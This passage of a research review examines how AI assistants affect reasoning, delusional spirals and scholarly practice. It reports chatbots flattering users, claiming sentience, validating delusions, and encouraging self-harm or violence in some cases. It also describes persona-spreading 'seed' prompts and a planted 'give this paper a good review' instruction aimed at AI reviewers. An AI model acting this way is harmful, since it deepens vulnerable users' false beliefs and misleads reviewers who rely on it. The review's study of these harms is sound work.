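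Some evidence suggests that people who rely more on AI assistants were already less inclined to think hard. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who enjoyed effortful thinking consulted the assistant less. In Lee and colleagues' survey, people who generally reflected on their work also reported more critical thinking when they used AI, which suggests that they brought the habit with them. However, greater confidence in the AI was still linked to less critical thinking after the analysis controlled for that habit, so a dislike of thinking probably doesn't fully explain the link.

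Causation could also run in both directions at once. Someone who dislikes hard thinking may turn to an assistant, get less practice, and then find thinking even harder.

### A survey with a reasoning test

In the April 2026 preprint *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Bari, Islam and colleagues gave people seven short reasoning problems to avoid relying on self-rated ability. One was the well-known puzzle about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, and another was to work out how long five workers would need for a job that takes ten workers ten days. On average, participants got 68% of the problems right.

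Participants who agreed more strongly that AI had reduced their patience to struggle with problems tended to score lower on the test, with a correlation of −0.36. But there were only 22 participants, mostly students, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.68 to +0.07, and the true correlation could be strong or absent. Two of the 22 may have used AI on the test, since only 20 reported that they hadn't.

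Bari and colleagues sorted the participants into three groups by their answers about AI. The group they called over-reliant had the lowest average score, and the group with mixed habits had the highest. The groups averaged about seven people each, so one or two good puzzle-solvers could have changed the order.

The result points in the same direction as Gerlich's but doesn't confirm it, because Bari and colleagues report no correlation between reasoning scores and the amount of AI use. Their finding is about lost patience, and people can be wrong about why they lost it. For example, a student who has always found puzzles frustrating may blame her impatience on the assistant she now uses to avoid them.

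### Young adults who feel dependent

In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (August 2026), Milton, Ajmani and colleagues asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week to describe dependence on AI in their own words. The participants answered an online questionnaire in the summer of 2025, and 74 of them, about a quarter, agreed that they were dependent. The researchers recruited through an intern newsletter and a paid survey site, so the share among young Americans in general could be quite different.

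Dependent participants typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week. Session length didn't clearly differ between the two groups. Milton and colleagues contrast this pattern with laws in some American states that require companion chatbots to warn users after three hours. A person who asks forty quick questions a day wouldn't see such a warning.

Many of the dependent participants described handing AI work they could have done themselves. One admitted that they "immediately ask AI for help before actually thinking about the solution". Another barely read assignment questions before copying the answers. A third couldn't start a project without brainstorming with AI, and a fourth felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision. These are the most direct descriptions of crowding out in the surveys, since people say they could have tried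 first but used the assistant instead. Milton and colleagues don't report how many participants said this. In Bari and colleagues' sample, 3 of the 22 participants said they asked AI immediately when they faced a difficult problem.

Some participants believed they were losing skills. A programmer who now spent more time reviewing code than writing it had noticed their coding skills starting to atrophy. Another participant knew they could learn new things without a chatbot but felt almost helpless when they tried. This loss of confidence could keep a person from practising even if they still have the ability. Others saw a trade-off, such as a student who reported getting better grades while learning less. A few reported benefits, including one who said a chatbot's feedback on how they communicated had made them more sociable.

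Participants who knew someone they considered dependent on AI described similar behaviour. One had a friend who paused every conversation to look things up with AI. Another thought a parent they knew was struggling because the parent had asked AI for a daily routine for their children, including bedtimes. Bystanders can notice habits that users overlook, but they see only part of a person's life. They may also mistake a reasonable request, such as a tired parent asking for a bedtime schedule, for a failure to think.

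Milton and colleagues also gave everyone items from existing scales of AI dependence. The participants who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the items, even "I rely too much on AI chatbots". The researchers conclude that the scales, several of which borrow from research on addiction, don't measure dependence as these users experience it. Alternatively, some people may use "dependent" to mean only that they use a tool constantly and would miss it, as they might say of a phone. Either way, a survey's estimate of how many people are dependent will vary greatly with its wording.

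The study didn't test anyone's skills, so it can't show whether the programmer had become worse at coding. But several participants had noticed a problem and carried on, like the chess students who kept pressing the button. This makes it less convincing to claim that people would stop if they noticed a problem.

### Following the same people over time

A panel study, which questions or tests the same people repeatedly, could help to establish which came first. In its simplest form, researchers measure everyone's unaided reasoning (R) and AI use (U) in two rounds, then estimate

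R₂ = a·R₁ + b·U₁

U₂ = c·U₁ + d·R₁

If b is negative, heavy users later reasoned worse than light users who had started with the same reasoning score, which would be consistent with harm from AI. If d is negative, weaker reasoners later used AI more than better reasoners who had started with the same level of use, as the innocent explanation predicts. A one-off survey provides only R₁ and U₁, so it can't estimate b or d.

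Two survey rounds would still leave the cause uncertain, because people who dislike thinking might both use more AI and improve more slowly for reasons unrelated to AI. With three or more rounds, researchers could compare each person with herself and check whether her reasoning declined after months in which she used AI more than usual.

Such a study should measure reasoning through supervised tests with fresh questions in each round, and measure persistence separately. Data on AI use should come from logs where possible, because the people who donated their chat histories for the research on oracle use often misjudged their own habits. The study should record what people ask for as well as how long they use AI, since a student who asks for objections to her own argument may spend as much time with an assistant as one who asks for a finished essay. It would also need to measure at the start,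 preferably before participants use AI much, how much they enjoy effortful thinking.

Panel research on AI has begun with mental health rather than reasoning. Milton and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues that used this kind of model to examine adolescents' dependence on AI and their mental health. Žnidarič and colleagues found that studies of AI and cognition follow people over time less often than studies of older technologies do. Among the latter are studies of screen time and attention in young children. Reviews of these studies found that early exposure can predict later attention problems, but also found signs that each may influence the other.

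## Case reports of devotion and delusion

Few people become devoted to a chatbot or deluded while using one, so a survey of a few hundred users reveals little about them. Most of the evidence comes from individual histories, the earliest from about sixty years ago.

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. It looked for a keyword in the user's sentence and used a fixed rule to turn the sentence into a reply. Its best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist. If a user typed "my boyfriend made me come here," the program changed the pronouns and replied "your boyfriend made you come here."

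In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was only a program, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording people's conversations with ELIZA, they accused him of wanting to spy on their intimate thoughts. He concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

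"Delusional" seems too strong a word for the secretary, who may only have wanted the privacy people want for a diary. But her story suggests that knowing how a program works doesn't stop someone from confiding in it.

### Enthusiasm, religion, devotion and delusion

News stories about people who worship AI often mix up four things. The mildest is enthusiasm for a product. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model felt cold, so the company soon brought the old one back. People have also campaigned for discontinued soft drinks, which doesn't require any false beliefs.

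Ordinary religious use is also different from worshipping a machine. *The Guru in Your Pocket* (Shipley, 2026) describes GitaGPT, which offers personal guidance from the Bhagavad Gita through AI avatars of the god Krishna. A Hindu who consults it presumably worships Krishna, not the software. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) examines Reddit discussions in which people described asking general-purpose chatbots about faith and the meaning of life. These users may defer too readily to a bad interpretation, but they could make the same mistake with a book or a preacher.

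In quasi-religious devotion, users treat the chatbot itself as a master, prophet or awakened being, as did the Claude users who gave it divine titles. Shipley, a scholar of religion, points out that AI has no shared creed or congregation. He describes a kind of charisma that develops with one user at a time, as each personal reply makes the chatbot seem more perceptive.

The DSM, the standard American psychiatric manual, defines delusions as beliefs that stay fixed despite conflicting evidence. Its glossary excludes beliefs that the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accepts, such as articles of faith. Someone who thinks a chatbot is conscious therefore isn't deluded merely because most experts disagree. It matters more whether any evidence could change her mind. The psychiatrist Tom Pollak (2026) warns against concentrating only on people who lose touch with reality, because a far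 larger group has had what could be called a revelatory or spiritual experience with AI.

### The chat histories of 19 people

Chat histories sometimes record a person moving from one of these states to another. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the histories of 19 people who reported, or whose relatives reported, that chatbots had caused them psychological harm. The histories contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The typical conversation had 14 messages, and the longest had 5,067.

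The researchers read samples and drew up 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient". They then used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. Most codes required a score of 7 to count as a match, while those about harm and a few others required a 9. Two researchers checked every message the model flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts.

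By this method, chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages on average across participants, though the paper's introduction says more than 80%. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot told the user that they or their ideas had grand significance, for instance that an idea would be worth billions. In 36.3%, it restated what the user had just written. The paper's definition of sycophancy is therefore broader than flattery, since ELIZA and good therapists also restate what people tell them. Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs.

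These rates may be too high. In 280 checks on randomly chosen messages, Gemini found a match 49 times, but a majority of the human raters did so only 25 times. Two participants wrote or received 48% of all the messages, so pooled rates largely reflect those two people.

The themes are more reliable, because the researchers reviewed all the histories themselves. Most participants' histories involved more than one.

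| Theme in Moore and colleagues' study | Participants (of 19) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Home-made scientific theories | 9 | A way to travel faster than light |
| AI sentience | 9 | A belief that the chatbot was suffering torment |
| Rituals | 6 | A special greeting to confirm the chatbot's identity |
| Supernatural powers | 4 | Telepathic contact with the chatbot |
| Being watched | 3 | A belief that others were observing the conversation |
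| Reporting discoveries to authorities | 2 | Telling space agencies about a way to see the future |

Many of these histories began with an ordinary request. One person asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with one of its characters after the chatbot wrote love letters in that character's voice. People feared losing "their" chatbot between sessions, so they often used the rituals to preserve its memory or check that it was still the same one.

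After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued more than twice as long as they did after other messages at a similar point. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, they continued more than 50% longer. Such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also be more likely to send or prompt them.

One of the 19 participants died by suicide. When participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, chatbots discouraged it or referred them to help in 56% of cases, but encouraged or assisted it in 10%. When participants expressed violent thoughts, chatbots discouraged violence in 17% of cases and encouraged it in 33%.

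Moore and colleagues can't estimate how common such histories are. They advertised for people whom chatbots had harmed, and received other histories through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people with these experiences. They then excluded histories that showed no sign of delusion, so they would have found delusions in every remaining participant however rare delusions are among users. They also had no histories from unharmed users, whom chatbots may praise just as much.

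GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the messages for which the researchers knew the model, but it was ChatGPT's default for much of the period. The histories therefore don't show that it was more dangerous than other models.

### Spiralism

Many people whom researchers have not identified as victims also believe they have awakened a conscious being in a chatbot. Adele Lopez, an independent AI safety researcher, looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and described a pattern among them in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). She called the beliefs "Spiralism".

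The Spiral seems to stand for AI unity, consciousness and growth. A user and an AI persona together are called a "dyad", the persona's self-awareness is called "the Flame", and the user is often called a "Flamebearer". Gizmodo lists other favourite words, including "resonance", "lattice" and "harmonics". Many posts contain alchemical symbols, especially triangles.

According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Verge, a typical case began with a long, personal conversation in which the user revealed something vulnerable and later asked what the chatbot believed. The chatbot gradually began to talk about AI rights and the secrets of the universe, and often asked the user to spread the message.

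Users did so partly through "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few with ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. Users also shared "spores", files that describe one persona so that a user can restore it later or move it to another company's model. Others set up websites and discussion groups or published manifestos, some of them explicitly intended to enter the training data of future models.

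Few people seem to have listened. SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi*, a Czech article on The Verge's reporting, notes that many of the accounts received almost no response and had an audience of one. A small audience may protect the public, but it also leaves the believer without critics. When two users pasted messages between their chatbots, the chatbots usually affirmed each other's self-awareness, which a user could easily mistake for independent confirmation.

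Lopez estimated there were about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that October, so even if all the cases came from ChatGPT, they would be about one in 80,000 users. The estimate is uncertain and can't include people who never posted about their beliefs.

Lopez compares the personas to parasites that use people to reproduce, though she doesn't think the harm need be intentional. The comparison fits the way seeds spread, but people also pass on chain letters, and explaining that doesn't require supposing that the letters have interests. Some users may simply believe they are helping a mistreated being. The shared vocabulary could come from users copying each other's prompts and from models being trained on much of the same mystical writing and science fiction. Lopez produced similar behaviour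 in a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before Spiralism spread, so the model couldn't have learned it from Spiralist posts. TechRepublic concludes that the mechanism remains unknown.

Lopez traced the vast majority of cases to GPT-4o, and posts fell sharply after OpenAI retired the model in February 2026. Why GPT-4o had this effect is less clear. Lopez dates the surge to the start of April 2025 and considers an update of 27 March the likelier cause, although press accounts often blame the flattering update of late April, which OpenAI withdrew after four days. Some people remained devoted without GPT-4o, since about half of the accounts Lopez had recorded were still active after its retirement.

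Lopez says most of these users were not psychotic, although she thinks most of the personas did harm by reinforcing false beliefs. She also found the users humbler than typical cranks. They often added that they might be wrong or knew little about the subject, which suggests some of them kept a little detachment.

### How one man lost his outside checks and got them back

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, has spoken publicly about his experience and later helped Moore and colleagues find participants. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reconstructed his case from his chat history for *The New York Times* in August 2025. That May, Brooks, who was 47 and had no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT to explain pi after watching a video about it with his eight-year-old son. He then suggested some of his own ideas about numbers, and the chatbot called them original and important.

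Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, Brooks became convinced that he had made a major discovery. According to Richard Lawler's summary in The Verge, the chatbot told Brooks he had found a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and create a force-field vest.

Brooks asked ChatGPT more than fifty times whether his discovery was real or whether he sounded delusional, and it reassured him each time. He was right to question the discovery, but he took his doubts to the source he needed to check. The friends he told couldn't judge the mathematics, and some became excited too. He wrote to experts and government agencies, but hardly anyone replied. This was a reason for doubt, but ChatGPT told him that people weren't responding because his findings were so serious.

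Brooks stopped believing in the discovery when he described it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero. He confronted ChatGPT, which eventually replied that the story wasn't real. The realisation devastated him, and he afterwards turned to others who had been through something similar.

When Hill and Freedman gave Gemini and Claude parts of Brooks's original conversation and let them continue it, both replied much as ChatGPT had, so Gemini probably helped Brooks because he went to it with a fresh description instead of three weeks of shared history. A second opinion from another assistant is much less useful if that assistant starts from the first one's conclusions.

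Other people lost outside checks on their beliefs in different ways. *Spiraling with ChatGPT* (Ha, 2025) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant who asked ChatGPT about the theory that reality is a simulation. The chatbot reportedly encouraged him to give up his anti-anxiety medication and cut off his friends and family, and he did. The journalist Miles Klee described another case to KQED, in which a man's wife was still trying to talk to him, but he feared that someone was spying on him and said that she wouldn't believe the secrets he knew. She eventually ended contact.

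Events can sometimes check a belief when people can't. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes how Micky Small, a Los Angeles writer, went to a beach to meet a supposed soulmate who never came. Events rarely disprove claims about consciousness or the structure of the universe so clearly.

Peer support can restore some of the human contact people have lost. Michigan Public (2026) reports on an online group whose members talk about their experiences, and whose moderators stress that it doesn't replace therapy. One member, James, had thought he was communicating with "a digital god". Members commonly describe hours of conversation in which a chatbot kept affirming them. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who had come through such spirals, including many of Moore and colleagues' participants. The interviewees'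 accounts matched the chat histories.

### An audit with a simulated user

Case histories can't show whether a different chatbot would have answered Brooks differently, because each happened only once. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots by having another AI model play the user. The simulated user started from 14 prompts about conspiracy theories, signs of psychosis or mania, and pseudoscience, and each conversation ran for 20 exchanges. The researchers used every prompt with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both on the ChatGPT website and through the API, which lets other software use a model, for a total of 56 conversations.

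Two research assistants graded each reply for four helpful behaviours, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and four harmful ones, such as flattering the user or treating a delusion as true. On the website, GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour was three times GPT-5's. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of flattery per reply, weighted by strength, and it flattered the user more often than it disagreed.

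The two models suggested outside help about equally often on the website, but at different times. GPT-4o did so most often around the fourth exchange and less often after that, while GPT-5 did so increasingly often towards the end. GPT-5's pattern seems better for someone whose beliefs are becoming more extreme.

Most researchers test models through the API, but Kirgis and colleagues found that this can be misleading. GPT-4o's harmful-behaviour score was nearly twice as high through the API as on the website, whereas GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. Results also changed over time. In an earlier API test in August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, but when Kirgis and colleagues used the same prompts in October, they found roughly the reverse. A company can therefore change how a chatbot responds to delusional ideas without renaming it, and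 a safety test may soon be out of date.

The audit was small, and the two assistants' grades for individual behaviours agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41. The simulated user had no body or daily life. In one conversation it claimed to be riding in an ambulance and then to be at a hospital, while the chat continued as if nothing had interrupted it. The audit can show that some chatbots give more encouragement than others, but not how many real people would believe something false as a result. It also excluded memory of earlier conversations and stopped after 20 exchanges, so it provides little evidence about cases that develop over weeks.

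### OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Michigan Public. That would be about 560,000 people a week at October 2025's 800 million weekly users, and 840,000 at the current 1.2 billion if the rate hasn't changed.

This is not the number of people ChatGPT has made ill. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 person in 300 (0.33%) has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users resemble the general population, well over two million of those 800 million would have had schizophrenia, and some would have shown signs of it in their conversations even if ChatGPT affected no one's health. Other people with psychosis may write nothing that reveals it.

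False alarms could also inflate the estimate, just as they could inflate the counts of rare problems in Claude conversations. The estimate does show that a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people will regularly talk with some who are in a psychiatric crisis. Its replies to them therefore matter, whatever caused the crisis.

### Whether chatbots cause delusions

Journalists often call these cases "AI psychosis". Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", because psychosis is a wider condition that can include hallucinations and disorganised thought, and they had no official diagnoses for their participants.

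On one view, chatbots give a new form to an illness that people would have had anyway. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients with schizophrenia who believed that a machine was controlling them, in one case through invisible wires attached to the bed. The machines didn't exist, so they can't have caused the illness. Lopez's observations also point to existing vulnerability. The best predictors of Spiralism seemed to her to be heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. But she worked from public posts and had no comparison group.

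Psychiatric records show that chatbots can be part of a patient's existing illness, but not how often they start one. Sidse Godske Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of a large Danish psychiatric service and found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have had harmful consequences. All of them were already receiving psychiatric care. There may have been other cases, since the notes depend on doctors asking about chatbots and writing down the answer.

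The opposing view is that a chatbot can help create a delusion. Tausk's patients imagined their machine's influence, but a chatbot does reply, and may agree. Moore and colleagues cite psychological models in which an unusual idea is more likely to become a delusion if other people validate it instead of testing it against reality. The simulations by Chandra and colleagues show that flattery alone could produce false certainty. According to TechRepublic, a 2026 review in *NPP—Digital Psychiatry and Neuroscience* proposes a similar "amplification spiral" as a hypothesis that needs clinical testing.

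The best clinical evidence for this view also shows how hard it is to isolate the chatbot's effect. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot first told her this was impossible but later encouraged her and assured her that she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication. About three months later, after she had stopped the medication and gone back to using chatbots, she had another episode.

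When symptoms return after a patient goes back to a suspected cause, the evidence for that cause is normally stronger. But before both episodes this patient had also been taking a prescribed stimulant and sleeping very little, and either can contribute to psychosis. Her symptoms could also have led to her chatbot use, since mania can keep people awake and make them talk for hours, including to a chatbot when nobody else is awake.

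Brooks's case is harder to explain by existing illness, because he had no such history and gave up the belief when he got a credible outside opinion. That quick recovery also makes it doubtful that he had a clinical delusion. He may have been a reasonably healthy man with a badly mistaken belief, and his case would then be less relevant to psychiatry and more relevant to how other users judge what an assistant tells them.

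Together, the cases make it likely that chatbots have strengthened people's false beliefs and delayed recovery from them. They are weaker evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Researchers could use hospital records to test whether chatbots cause new cases or only give existing illness a new form. If they only give it a new form, more patients will have delusions about AI, but the number of people with a first episode of psychosis won't rise. If chatbots cause many new cases, first episodes should be more common among heavy users than among otherwise similar people who rarely use them.

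## Detachment among scholars

Educated people were losing their detachment from attractive ideas long before chatbots, so scholars may lose it with AI assistants too, despite having more safeguards than most people. Allan Brooks had no one nearby who could judge his mathematics, whereas scholars have colleagues who can judge their work, reviewers who look for mistakes, and years of training in doubting what they read.

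### Theories that explained everything

The philosopher Karl Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, recalled his student days in Vienna in 1919, when several of his friends admired the theories of Karl Marx, Sigmund Freud or the psychologist Alfred Adler. Studying these theories seemed to affect them like "an intellectual conversion or revelation", and afterwards they saw confirmations everywhere. A Marxist found them on every page of the newspaper, and even in what the paper left out. Believers could also explain away their critics by attributing objections to class interest or to repressions that needed treatment.

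Popper told Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case immediately, though he had never seen the child, and said his "thousandfold experience" made him sure. Popper suspected that Adler had interpreted all the earlier cases through the theory too, so they showed only that he could apply it to them. Popper thought Adler's theory could explain a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one equally well. Einstein's theory, by contrast, predicted that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, and it would have failed if astronomers had found no shift. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if the result could have gone against the theory.

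Like Adler's theory, an AI assistant always has an answer, and its users may get the same pleasant feeling that everything makes sense. But it has no single doctrine to convert them to. It can explain a strike in Marxist terms to one user and in Freudian terms to another, then criticise both explanations if asked. Many of its answers, such as a date or a line of code, are also easy to refute if they are wrong.

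The greater danger is that an assistant can help a scholar fit awkward results to any theory, as Adler did with his own. She can paste in a result, ask how it fits her hypothesis and get a plausible reply, much as people developing amateur physics theories with chatbots did. To meet Popper's standard, she would have to decide before seeing the data what result would refute her hypothesis.

Popper's friends were students and Adler was a doctor, so education didn't protect them. But Popper chose these examples to illustrate his philosophy, and they don't show how common such conversions were.

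### Illusions of understanding

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue that scientists have their own reasons for trusting AI too much. In recent papers about how AI might improve research, they found scientists hoping it would fill four roles.

| Role | What scientists hope AI will do |
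|---|---|
| Oracle | Search and summarise the literature, and suggest hypotheses |
| Surrogate | Replace data that are hard to collect, for example by simulating people who answer surveys |
| Quant | Analyse data too large or complex for people |
| Arbiter | Judge papers and grant proposals, or predict which findings other scientists could repeat |

In all four roles, scientists expect AI to be faster and less biased than they are. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people trusted AI more when a task seemed objective, required deliberation or came with a heavy workload. Much scientific research fits that description. Scientists' respect for objectivity, which ought to make them careful, could therefore lead them to defer to AI.

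Messeri and Crockett expect this trust to produce three illusions. A scientist under the illusion of explanatory depth thinks she understands something because a model predicts it accurately. Scientists under the illusion of exploratory breadth believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit AI tools. Those under the illusion of objectivity believe that AI has no point of view, or represents everyone's, although it reflects its training data and its developers. Messeri and Crockett connect the illusions of breadth and objectivity with scientific "monocultures", in which one approach to research displaces the others. They think that better models won't solve the problem and may make it worse because scientists would trust them more.

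The article makes an argument and reports no experiment of its own. Its evidence for the illusion of depth comes mostly from studies of the general public and students, who overestimated their own knowledge after searching the internet for explanations or answering test questions with AI. The pupils in the Turkish mathematics trial made the same mistake. Messeri and Crockett leave open whether expertise protects scientists, among other questions for future research. They suggest that the risks may be low when a scientist uses AI for work she could do herself, such as writing code. But the physicians who accepted faulty diagnostic advice from ChatGPT were working in their own field, so competence alone may not protect against these errors.

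### Narrower topics

The claim about breadth is easier to test because researchers can measure how varied published work is. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. *Nature* has since published the study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*.

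Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI, and checked the results against experts' judgments. The model identified 310,957 papers that did, less than 1% of the total. Another model assigned each paper a position in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew samples of papers that used AI and papers that didn't, and compared how much of the space each sample covered.

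Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it could expect to lead a project after 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 years for those who didn't. But as a group, the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. This was true in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of their subfields. Work using AI was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, which may help each scientist's career but leave gaps where data is scarce.

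Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. Productive scientists might adopt AI sooner, although the advantages remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers. Most of the study period came before ChatGPT, and much of the AI was software for tasks such as classifying images. A chemist who asked a chatbot to summarise the literature and didn't mention it would count as working without AI. The study is therefore mainly about AI as a laboratory instrument, and its results for the newest models are preliminary.

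Even proof that AI narrows the range of subjects scientists study would be only indirect evidence about detachment, which concerns how they treat claims. A hundred teams testing the same drug may be more sceptical than a hundred teams that each promote a different one. Hao and colleagues say that overlapping work may help scientists repeat and extend each other's findings. They also report a slightly more relevant result, that papers citing the same AI study were 22% less likely to engage with each other than papers citing the same non-AI study. The mutual scrutiny in Merton's norms depends on scientists reading their rivals' work, which they can do without citing it.

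Other large studies disagree about whether AI makes research less original. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, analysed more than a million publications and defined creativity as novelty combined with citations. Papers using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for creativity. This doesn't contradict Hao and colleagues, since papers can each combine ideas unusually and still cluster around the same subjects. But the creativity measure may partly reflect fashion, because it includes citations. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, examined 227 million works and found that research using AI was concentrated in fewer topics and cited more often. In most fields, it was also retracted more often.

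The effect could change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes safe, incremental research more attractive, while highly capable AI leads scientists to explore more.

### Fewer negative results

Scientists show detachment more directly when they report that an effect they looked for isn't there. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 26 AI systems to propose hypotheses about puzzles from recent preprints. People seldom propose that there is no effect or no difference, but every system did so even less often. A scientist who relies on AI for hypotheses may therefore get many ideas, but few that predict no effect.

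Bao and colleagues also analysed 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science. The share whose abstracts reported no negative results had been falling for years, then rose after ChatGPT's release. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that ChatGPT was the cause. An assistant that shortens an abstract might also drop a negative result that the paper still reports. James Evans worked on both this study and Hao and colleagues' study, so the two aren't fully independent.

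### Whether experience brings caution

A survey from the same project offers some evidence on whether scholars become warier with experience. Bao and colleagues invited scientists with recent preprints to judge AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers, and 6,749 did so. They rated how new, feasible and probable the ideas were, and their own willingness to adopt them.

The more senior scientists were slightly less willing to adopt the ideas, but they didn't rate the quality any lower, so their reluctance isn't evidence that they were better at spotting weak suggestions. They may just have had enough ideas of their own. Scientists who had used more AI in their earlier papers were no more favourable than others once the analysis accounted for quality. All the hypotheses came from AI, so the survey can't distinguish distrust of AI from distrust of other people's suggestions. Each scientist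 answered the survey only once, so it doesn't show whether anyone became warier.

Scientists' trust in AI shows some signs of being calibrated. Senior social scientists were the most reluctant, and social scientists also gave the AI's ideas the lowest ratings. Across fields, scientists cared more about how probable an idea seemed than how new it was. But they also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, considering these less novel but more likely to be true. People had this weakness before AI, and an assistant with access to a scholar's previous work could easily cater to it.

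### References to papers that don't exist

Invented references are better evidence that scholars accept AI output without checking it, because nobody can have read a paper that doesn't exist. Language models can produce a convincing citation by combining real authors, a real journal and a made-up title. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz and colleagues. They found at least one invented reference in 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025, and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

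Knowing that language models invent references doesn't protect authors who don't look them up. People who study these models are among the best placed to know, yet they have also made this mistake. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked every paper from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with invented references. The rate rose from 0.28% of papers to 2.59% in a year, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

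Some of these errors have a more innocent explanation. Naddaf and Quill (2026) report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a garbled reference to his own preprint in a dental journal. One of the dental paper's authors said that they had checked all the references ChatGPT suggested, but that a corrupted one had slipped in during drafting. A scholar can therefore read a real paper and later let a tool corrupt the citation. Failing to check the final list is still a lapse, but a smaller one than citing a paper she never opened.

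Topaz says many of the errors are probably honest mistakes, since 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that four large collections of papers had 146,932 invented references in 2025, also spread thinly over many papers. Invented references were more common in fields whose authors seemed to use language models more.

This carelessness may have causes other than reliance on AI. Aiken et al. (2026) argue that pressure to publish makes AI tools attractive regardless of their effect on rigour or understanding. A researcher under that pressure may skip checking her references even though she knows she should. Scholars also misquoted each other and cited irrelevant work before ChatGPT. The research-ethics scholar Mohammad Hosseini told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased citations of real papers are a bigger problem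 than invented ones and much harder to detect.

### Reviewers and automated checks

Peer review has a mixed record here as a safeguard against careless authors. More than 100 of the papers that Sakai and colleagues identified had passed review at a single 2025 conference, for either its main programme or an associated volume. As of February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers in Topaz's audit.

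Journals catch many invented references before publication. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a journal of political economy, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 for containing invented references. The head of Grounded AI, which sells software for checking references, said the company flags about ten times as many suspect citations in submissions as in published work.

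Reviewers may use AI themselves. Another Retraction Watch article, *'Give this paper a good review'*, takes its title from an instruction to AI reviewers that appeared in published papers. This suggests that some authors expect reviewers to delegate reviewing to a chatbot, but it doesn't show how many reviewers do.

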